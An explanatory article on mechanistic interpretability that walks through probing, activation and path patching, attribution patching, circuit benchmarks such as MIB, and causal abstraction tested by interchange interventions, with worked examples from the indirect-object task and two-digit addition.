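# Finding the activation subspaces that cause a neural network's behaviour on a task

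## What does it mean for part of a network's internal state to cause its behaviour?

An activation subspace is a set of directions in the internal state of a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use the idea to study which combinations of the thousands of numbers computed by a network affect its answer. They mostly do this by experiment, overwriting part of the network's state partway through a run and recording how the output changes. Most of these experiments concern language models, which predict the next word of a text.

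Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate value of a network and trace any output back through the arithmetic, so in that sense they already have all the causes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Causal Abstraction*, but point out that such an account doesn't help people understand the principles behind the output. A useful causal explanation identifies a part of the state that can be described in terms people understand, such as "the name that occurs twice", and where a different value would have led to a different answer.

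### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small, has 12 layers. An activation, or state, is the vector that the network computes for one input at one place, called the site, such as the output of layer 6 at the fourth token.

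Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers work on a running total. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step):

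h_ℓ = h_0 + everything that the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ have added

Here h_0 is the token's vector as it enters the first layer. This picture comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A state late in the network mixes information about many different things from many earlier components, so overwriting the whole state overwrites all of it. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

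### Directions, subspaces and rank

Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a piece of information can lie along any direction, that is, in any fixed weighted mix of all the coordinates. A single coordinate therefore need not stand for one thing. Most of the methods assume that concepts lie along straight directions, a hypothesis with a fair amount of support and some known exceptions.

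Projection measures how much of a state lies along a direction. For example, a toy state with two numbers, h = (3, 1), can be projected onto the direction d = (1, 1)/√2, which has length one. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives dᵀh = 4/√2, or about 2.83. Multiplying d by that amount gives (2, 2), the part of h along d. The remainder, h − (2, 2) = (1, −1), is at right angles to d.

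A subspace can contain several independent directions. If k perpendicular directions of length one form the columns of a matrix P, the subspace they span has rank k. The k entries of Pᵀh are the amounts of each direction in h, and multiplying them by P gives PPᵀh, a vector with as many entries as h. In the toy case, P has the single column d, every entry of PPᵀ is 0.5, and PPᵀh is again (2, 2).

One form of ablation subtracts the projection from the activation, giving h − PPᵀh. This removes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies it to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, where removing k directions leaves 5,120 − k dimensions intact. A subspace of rank one or ten is therefore a very small part of the whole space.

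### Why decoding information does not show that the network uses it

Probing is the older way to look for information in a state. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on activations to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of the verb. An accurate probe shows that the property can be decoded from the state, but not whether the network uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network's state can contain information that is useless for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any judgement. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' states with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Much of that information probably came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started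 with, so a state can contain information merely because the input did.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied this question in BERT, an early language model, by deleting the directions from which a probe could predict a property and then measuring how well the model still predicted words. Probes detected the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but word prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after the deletion. For coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), probe accuracy was only slightly higher, at 92%, but the deletion cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage across the six properties studied, though that is a small sample. The result for phrase starts also does not prove that the model made no use of the deleted copy of the information, because,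 as Barez and colleagues note, a network can keep the same information in a second form.

A single probe can use some features that strongly affect the model's answer and others that affect it less. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct model. They split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Deleting 16 features to which both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 such features flipped it on 27%. Deleting 16 features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped it on 6%, and deleting 16 random features flipped it on 1%. The difference between the shared and probe-only features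 was smaller when the team repeated the experiment on fresh samples (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order was the same every time.

Probes can also understate a state's role, so relying on them alone can lead an experimenter to the wrong layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. In its last layers, probes could predict the total count from the state at a single object with over 90% accuracy, but overwriting that state changed nothing. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same position, but copying one object's state from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two.

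A direction that decodes a variable well may still be a poor means of controlling behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed the Pythia family of language models through training. Probes recovered the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on, but adding the probe's direction to the state had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. This is unsurprising early in training, when the larger models' answers were close to chance. But adding the direction worked no better at the final checkpoints, even though those answers had improved a great deal.

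An intervention avoids the problem because it involves no separate classifier. The network's own later layers process the altered state, so the output can change only if those layers depend on what the researcher altered. Networks also suit this kind of experiment unusually well. Geiger and colleagues point out that a researcher can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, unlike in a brain or an economy.

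### Patching a subspace from one input into another

Deleting part of a state may give the later layers an input unlike any they have received before. Activation patching instead replaces that part with the value the network computes on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The researcher runs the network on the source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activation at a chosen site. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", and overwrites the activation at the same site with the stored one. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the site matters for recalling where a landmark is.

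Papers use different terms for activation patching and its inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for the technique, including causal tracing and resample ablation. Many papers refer to clean and corrupted inputs, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, calls the base input the "target".

Patching can also replace only a part of the state. Write h_b for the state at the site on the base input and h_s for the state there on the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define the subspace patch as replacing h_b by

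h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The formula subtracts the base state from the source state, projects the difference onto the subspace, and adds the result to the base state. In the toy example, let h_b = (3, 1) and h_s = (1, 5). The difference is (−2, 4), its projection onto d is (1, 1), and the patched state is (4, 2). The patched state has the same component along d as the source, (3, 3), and the same component perpendicular to d as the base, (1, −1). The vector (4, 2) occurred in neither run, and the network might not produce it on any input, which is one reason to be careful about what such experiments prove.

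Several familiar interventions are special cases of this patch. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes that the same formula replaces the entire vector when P is the identity matrix. This is whole-state patching, which is done without learning or selecting a subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the case where the columns of P are coordinate axes, so the patch replaces individual neurons. P can also come from a probe or from distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace by training on the effects of the swap.

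Makelov and colleagues observe that a patch along a single direction works only if the two inputs produce different values along that direction and the later layers respond to a change in that value. The patch swaps the two values, so it has no effect if they are the same.

### The running example: who gets the apple?

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small. They liked it because a short procedure solves it: list the names, strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. A researcher can therefore say in advance what intermediate information the network might compute, such as which name is repeated.

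The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so this corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although the right name's average probability was only 49%, because words other than the two names can also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the right name must be the predicted next word, and reports 79.7% for the same model.

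For a source input, change the second "John" to "Mary": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". Now the answer is "John". Let z be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, here "John" minus "Mary". The total effect of swapping the whole input is

T = z(source) − z(base)

If the model gave each sentence's right answer the average lead of 3.56, z would go from −3.56 to +3.56, and T would be 7.12. A patch that brought z to 0 would leave the two names tied and have an effect of half T. Tanyel and Ayvaz report effects as multiples of T. A graded measure like this registers partial shifts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts, so it doesn't register shifts that leave the network's answer unchanged.

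A whole-state patch has an effect of exactly T when it covers everything through which the input can still influence the output. Patching every token position of one layer does this, and so does patching the last layer's output at the final position, because the rest of the computation is then the same as it would be on the source input. A patch at a single position in an earlier layer can have a smaller effect. In one pair of movie reviews that Tanyel and Ayvaz ran through the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the texts differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

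### Locating a site, isolating a subspace, naming it

Research of this kind has three aims, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the next. The first is to locate the layers, positions or components where a patch changes the answer, and whole-state patching is enough for that. But we learn little from this about how the network computes the answer there. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong effect may account for only a small part of the mechanism.

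Isolating a subspace means finding which directions within the site produce the effect, in the hope that a few are enough. *Talking Heads*, a study of how the layers of language models pass information to one another, found that earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions.

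A successful patch can leave it unclear what the subspace represents. Suppose that swapping one direction between the two apple sentences changes the network's output from "Mary" to "John". The direction might represent the repeated name itself, which changes from John to Mary. It might equally represent that name's position in the opening clause, which changes from second to first. Because both properties change together, these two sentences can't show which one the direction represents.

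A third sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", can show whether the direction carries the repeated name or its place. The repeated name is John, as in the base sentence, but it now comes first. Suppose a researcher uses this sentence as the source and swaps the same direction into the original base run. If the direction carries the name, the answer should stay "Mary". If it carries the place, the later layers should treat the first name in the base sentence, Mary, as the repeated one, and the answer should become "John".

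## How do researchers find where in the network a task is carried out?

A single patch tests one site. To find where the network carries out a task, researchers repeat the patch across layers, token positions and components, which they call a sweep, and map the effect at each site.

### A sweep, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the usual procedure. The researcher chooses two similar inputs that lead to different answers, patches one site and records the change in the output, then repeats this for every other site of interest.

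To make sites comparable, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide each effect by the total effect T:

E = (z(patched) − z(base)) / T

A site scores 0 if patching it does nothing and 1 if it does as much as changing the whole input.

The apple sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma, so a sweep over the outputs of GPT-2 small's 12 layers covers 168 states. Suppose the source is the sentence in which Mary gives the apple. The first nine tokens are the same in both sentences, and in this kind of model a token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so patching those nine changes nothing. The tenth token, the giver's name, is the only difference between the inputs, so patching its state before the first layer scores exactly 1. Patching the last token's state after the final layer also scores 1. The researcher learns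 from the sweep where, between these two points, the information passes from the giver's name to the end of the sentence.

Sweeps work on other kinds of network too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes patching each MLP of a sound-classification network, with a recording of a vacuum cleaner as the source and one of rain as the base. Patching the first MLP raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753. Patching any one of the first three MLPs changed the network's answer, though these results come from a single pair of recordings.

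Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse sites, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and moving to single components later. They also recommend measuring effects by the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits. Probabilities can mislead because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also improve merely because a patch damages the network and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

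### How the choice of inputs decides what a sweep finds

A sweep can find only sites whose states differ between the two inputs. If the base is "The Colosseum is in", according to Heimersheim and Nanda, a source about the Louvre locates where the network handles the landmark, while an Italian translation locates where it represents the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates where it selects which fact to recall. A sweep misses components that work the same way on both inputs, even if the task depends on them. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that represents only that the answer should be a country.

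Zhang and Nanda showed how much this matters for the apple task by looking for three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which are attention heads that copy the remaining name to the output. When they changed only the giver's name to the other name, a sweep by logit difference found one of the three. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. The first change alters which name is the answer but leaves the names in the opening clause alone, while the second alters the names that these heads copy. Both maps are correct, but someone who ran only the first sweep could easily conclude that two of the heads did nothing.

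### What to put in place of the activation

Replacing an activation with one from a source input is only one option. The main alternatives remove different things, so they answer different questions.

| Replacement | What it leaves in place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a source input | Whatever the two inputs share | Does this site carry the difference between the inputs? |
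| Mean over a reference set | Whatever is constant across the set | Does the network need what varies at this site? |
| Zero | Nothing at the site | Does the network need anything from this site, including a constant offset? |
| Original activation, in a run with noise on the key words | The words without noise | Can this site alone bring the answer back? |

Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a component's usual output even when that output carries no information about the sentence. They instead replaced each output with its mean over a reference set of sentences with three unrelated names. A mean over sentences from the apple task would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, because every sentence in that task repeats a name.

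Adding noise and changing words can give quite different results about where a task is carried out. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16. Swapping in another subject gave a peak between a fifth and a half as high. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swapping words gave the sharper peak, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the effect.

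They did find signs that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On normal apple-type sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a word swap, the two names exchanged roles, but after noise the heads split their attention between them (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the original output of the heads that normally steer the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a word swap (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). This evidence comes from one task in one small model, but it is a good reason to prefer a word swap where a suitable pair exists.

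### From mediation analysis to path patching

These experiments grew out of causal mediation analysis, a method for studying how a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which also affects their health. The indirect effect is the part of the drug's total effect that comes from the aspirin, and the direct effect is the rest.

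Vig and colleagues measured how much of a word's effect on a model's output passes through particular neurons and attention heads. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, which passes through a component, they used activation patching: they kept "nurse" and set that component to the value it takes with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the component at its value for "nurse". On a related test with pronouns, patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching them all.

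Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and called their method causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, once normally and once with noise added to the subject's name. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one state at a time to its value from the normal run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

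Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs store the facts, but the patches alone can't establish this. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, and that the parameters that produced it may be elsewhere.

An ordinary patch also changes everything downstream of the site, so it can't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate these effects. They replaced a head's output only along chosen routes, for example from the head to the logits through the residual stream and MLPs but not through any other head. Working backwards from the output, they first found the name movers, then the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and then the heads that detect the repetition. Together, these formed a circuit of 26 attention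 heads, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed path patching into a general formalism for stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

### Estimating the effects from a gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site, and in a large network there are far more connections than components. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. Write m(h) for the output measure, such as the logit difference, when the state at a site is h. Its gradient, ∇m, lists how fast m changes as each number in h increases. For a small change δ, calculus gives

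m(h_b + δ) ≈ m(h_b) + δ·∇m(h_b)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A whole-state patch makes the change δ = h_s − h_b, so its effect is approximately

(h_s − h_b)·∇m(h_b)

One backward pass computes the gradient at every site, so the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many sites there are, as Cirillo and colleagues note. For a subspace, researchers project the difference onto it before multiplying by the same gradient, which gives the estimate PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)·∇m(h_b). For a connection between two components, they multiply the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input, a method called edge attribution patching.

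The estimate is exact if m changes at a constant rate between the two states, but networks contain many thresholds and saturating functions. Suppose the state h is a single number, and m stays at 0 until h reaches 1, then rises by one for each unit of h. A patch from h_b = 0 to h_s = 3 raises m by 2. But the slope at h_b is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the slope along the way:

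effect = (h_s − h_b)·(average of ∇m on the straight line from h_b to h_s)

This is an identity with infinitely many points on the line, and a few points often give a close approximation. In the toy case, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 2/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the true effect, 2. One version of the method moves the activations at each layer along such a line, which requires a separate set of runs per layer. Another version needs less computation because it moves only the input vectors, and the network computes everything after them. The activations at a later site may then not follow a straight line, so the identity no longer holds exactly there.

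### Why single effects can mislead

Measuring effects one at a time can mislead researchers even when each measurement is exact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imagined circuit that needs both words of "Nobel Peace" to complete the phrase with "Prize". If a researcher starts from a run on two random words and restores only the information about "Nobel", the circuit still doesn't produce "Prize", because the information about "Peace" is missing. If the researcher instead starts from the intact run and damages the information about either word, the circuit fails. Only damaging finds the sites for both words here, because it tests whether a site is necessary, whereas restoring tests whether a site is sufficient.

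The opposite happens when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Damaging one has no effect because the other still works, while restoring either brings the answer back. Real networks contain such backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of the same phenomenon, known as the Hydra effect, in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the disabled component's contribution. A researcher who measured only the drop in the output would have estimated that contribution at less than a third of its true size.

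Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small still did well on the apple task when they removed any single MLP after the first, but failed completely when they removed all of those MLPs. Restoring MLPs together can likewise have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLPs at once, the peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single effects. But for the attention heads that Vig and colleagues studied, the sum differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%.

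Some components make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the right name's score, perhaps to make the network less confident when it is wrong. A circuit that leaves them out can do better than the full network, so it is unclear what counts as a good score for a circuit.

### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark with one track for circuits and another for causal variables, dealt with this by using two scores. A method first ranks the connections, or edges, in a network. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked fraction k as the circuit and replaces everything else with activations from a source input. For the apple task the source has a third name in place of the giver's ("Bob gave an apple to"). With m now the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

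f(k) = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full network) − m(empty circuit))

A circuit with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the full network. Mueller and colleagues measured f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against k, the fraction of edges in the circuit. Higher is better, and CPR can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, and f above 1 counts as error too. Both metrics average over all circuit sizes, so circuits with under 1% of the edges get only 1% of the weight.

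They also trained a small network to carry out the apple task using a known circuit. This let them check directly how well each method separates true edges from false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | CMD, apple task, GPT-2 small | CMD, apple task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
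| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over all edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Exact patching narrowly outperformed the attribution methods on GPT-2 small but did far worse than them on Qwen. On the known circuit, it did worse than chance. These failures are surprising because the attribution methods only approximate the quantity that exact patching computes.

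Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching did badly on three of the tests. It was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which would make its rankings less reliable. It also measures each edge alone, whereas the benchmark removes many edges together. The second reason can't by itself explain why exact patching did worse than attribution methods, because they also score each edge separately. The learned mask does take many edges into account at once, and it beat exact patching on all three tests, but integrated gradients on activations beat the mask on all three as well. The smaller number of examples therefore seems the more promising explanation, though the published scores don't settle it.

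On the other metric, CPR, exact patching scored 1.21 on the apple task in Qwen. Plain edge attribution patching scored only 0.26, slightly below a random ranking at 0.28, while integrated gradients on inputs scored 1.63. Integrated gradients therefore beat exact patching on both metrics, but plain attribution beat it on only one. Exact patching was also too slow to run on the benchmark's two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

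*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight new methods. Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the rankings of three attribution methods and a learned mask. This combined method reached a CPR of 2.43 on the apple task in GPT-2 small, just above exact patching at 2.39 on the same hidden test set, and a CMD of 0.04 on multiple choice in Qwen. But the team entered only 3 of the 11 combinations of task and model.

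Yaniv Nikankin's team noticed that an edge could seem helpful on some examples and harmful on others. They resampled the training data, dropped the edges whose sign was inconsistent across the resamples, and chose circuits with a fixed share of helpful edges. On the apple task in Qwen, their method matched the best earlier one, with a CMD of 0.01. On multiple choice in Llama it did worse than integrated gradients, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.12 to 0.14. Nicolò Brunello's team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method did as well as any on the apple task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but did worse than exact edge patching on the same task in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly the best overall and that the best one depends on the metric.

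## How is a claim about an internal variable tested by swapping activations?

A circuit shows which components a task depends on, but not what they compute. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model adds two-digit numbers by the method taught at school, and that one subspace of the residual stream holds the carried 1. The researcher can test this by writing the school method out as an algorithm, then changing the carry in both the algorithm and the subspace. If the claim is right, the algorithm's answer and the model's answer should change in the same way.

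### The algorithm and its alignment with the network

Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. It defines when a simple model of causes and effects is an accurate summary of a more detailed one. The simple model, called the high-level causal model, consists of variables and a rule for computing each one. Mueller and colleagues use a model of addition with these rules:

carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

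last digit of the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones digits

leading digits of the answer = sum of the tens digits + carry

An alignment pairs each variable with a part of the network. Here it might pair the carry with two directions in the residual stream at the second number.

The alignment is correct only if two procedures always give the same result. In one, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates its states into values of the algorithm's variables. In the other, the researcher first translates the intervention and then carries it out on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as

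τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L_i is the network under the intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm under the matching intervention. The map τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

Geiger and colleagues use ordinary runs to translate the network's numerical states into carry values, because nobody knows in advance which states stand for a carry of 1. The network's state on 30+47 stands for a carry of 0, because the algorithm computes a carry of 0 on that sum. If two sums with different carries produced the same state, no translation would exist and the alignment would be wrong.

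### Swapping the carry

For example, suppose the base input is 17+25 and the source input is 30+47. On the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the last digit is 2, the carry is 1 and the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The answer is 42. On the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. If the algorithm runs on 17+25 again with the carry set to 0, its value on the source, the last digit is still 2 but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32.

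The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by running it on "17+25=" and replacing the part of its state that lies in the proposed subspace with the value from "30+47=". The network should now answer 32, which is wrong for both sums. This paired operation is called an interchange intervention.

Whether a result supports the carry hypothesis depends on what other hypotheses predict for the same pair. The table shows what the network would answer if the subspace held the carry, and what it would answer if the subspace held each of three alternatives instead.

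| What the subspace holds | Base 17+25, source 30+47 | Base 17+25, source 38+46 | Base 17+75, source 11+71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carry | 32 | 42 | 82 |
| The full sum of the ones digits | 37 | 44 | 82 |
| The whole answer | 77 | 84 | 82 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 42 | 42 | 92 |

The pair 17+25 and 30+47 distinguishes all four hypotheses. If the source is 38+46 instead, both sums carry a one, so swapping a subspace that holds the carry gives the same result as swapping one that has no effect on the output. The sums 17+75 and 11+71 differ in the carry, but the tens digits being added and the last digit of the answer are the same. The swap is therefore less likely to disturb something else, but a subspace that copies over the source's answer would also pass the test.

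Mueller and colleagues use pairs of sums with different carries, like 17+75 and 11+71, for half of their addition trials and random pairs for the other half. Two random sums have different carries only about half the time. Swapping a subspace that the network ignores would therefore match the algorithm's output on about half of the random pairs and none of the others. That gives a score of about 25%, so a score has to be well above 25% to be evidence for the claim.

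Their multiple-choice task also needs carefully chosen sources. In the proposed algorithm, the model first finds the position of the right option and then reads off its letter. Suppose the base answer is D, the fourth option, and the source uses the same letters but its answer is B. Swapping either the position or the letter then gives B. To separate the two, Mueller and colleagues also change the source's letters. If these are P, Q, R and S and the second option is right, swapping the position gives B, the base's second letter, but swapping the letter gives Q.

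### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers summarise many such trials by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of scores. A researcher defines another score by choosing how to compare the two results, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarise the comparisons. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

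*PLOT* (2026) points out that a high IIA supports the alignment on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. IIA also compares only the final answers, while the equation above covers every variable. An algorithm with an extra step that never affects its answer could therefore score 100%, even if nothing in the network corresponds to that step. As for the carry variable, Mueller and colleagues found at best weak evidence that the language models they tested have one.

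### Separate neurons, or a change of basis

The simplest alignments give each variable its own neurons. If the equation holds for such an alignment, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that meets this condition. The network receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then checks whether the two results agree.

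Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a simplified version in which the inputs are numbers. Two neurons compare the first pair:

n_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2) and n_2 = max(0, x_2 − x_1)

The neurons n_1 and n_2 are both 0 if the first pair of numbers match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Another two neurons compare the second pair in the same way. Suppose the first pair matches in the base input but not in the source. Swapping n_1 and n_2 then changes "match" to "mismatch" for the first pair and doesn't affect the comparison of the second pair.

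The original network takes four shapes, each of which can be one of three kinds, so it has only 81 possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues could therefore check every interchange intervention. There are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each comparison, and 531,441 combinations when each comparison comes from its own source. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers have to test a sample.

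Training doesn't usually produce such tidy networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not match the comparisons to separate groups of neurons in a network trained on the same task, but found the comparisons after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows why a rotation can be necessary. A network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two middle neurons hold a and b turned through 20 degrees:

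n_1 = 0.94a + 0.34b and n_2 = −0.34a + 0.94b

The last step undoes the rotation and checks whether a + b equals 2.

The base input has a = 0 and b = 1, and the source input has a = 1 and b = 0. The answer to both is "false", but copying only a from the source into the base should give "true". The middle neurons are (0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.94, −0.34) on the source. Swapping only the first neuron gives (0.94, 0.94), so a + b is 1.77. Swapping only the second makes a + b 0.23, and swapping both makes it 1. The network answers "false" in all three cases. But a lies along the direction d = (0.94, −0.34). A subspace patch along d changes the state to (1.28, 0.60), so a + b is 2 and the network answers "true".

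The rotation loses no information because it can be reversed. Geiger, Harding and Icard call an algorithm an abstraction-under-translation if it becomes a constructive abstraction after a reversible change like this.

### One framework for several methods

Geiger and colleagues argue that many other methods can be understood as tests of the same equation. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on the network, and path patching nests several such interventions. The other methods correspond to high-level models with only three variables.

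| Method | High-level model | What an exact fit would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | The input affects a component, which affects the output | The input affects the output only through that component |
| Concept erasure | The input and an on/off switch for "concept erased" affect the output | Erasing the concept causes the expected errors and no others |
| Circuit analysis | The input and a switch for "everything outside the circuit removed" affect the output | The circuit alone is enough for the task |
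| Causal scrubbing | The input and a switch for "activations resampled" affect the output | The task survives every replacement that the hypothesis allows |

Some of these methods test much weaker claims than others. The model for concept erasure has a variable for whether the researcher has erased the concept, but none for the concept itself. For example, when Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from BERT, its word predictions got worse. This showed that the deleted directions affected its predictions, but not what BERT would have predicted if a noun had been a verb.

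The framework doesn't specify which test to use. Lorenz and Tull (2026) derive several versions of causal abstraction from one general equation in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, but they note that researchers don't agree on which version suits which situation.

### What causal scrubbing adds

A single swap leaves the rest of the network's state unchanged from the base input, so it can't show whether the network also depends on information that the algorithm leaves out. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that replaces everything the hypothesis allows to be replaced in the same run.

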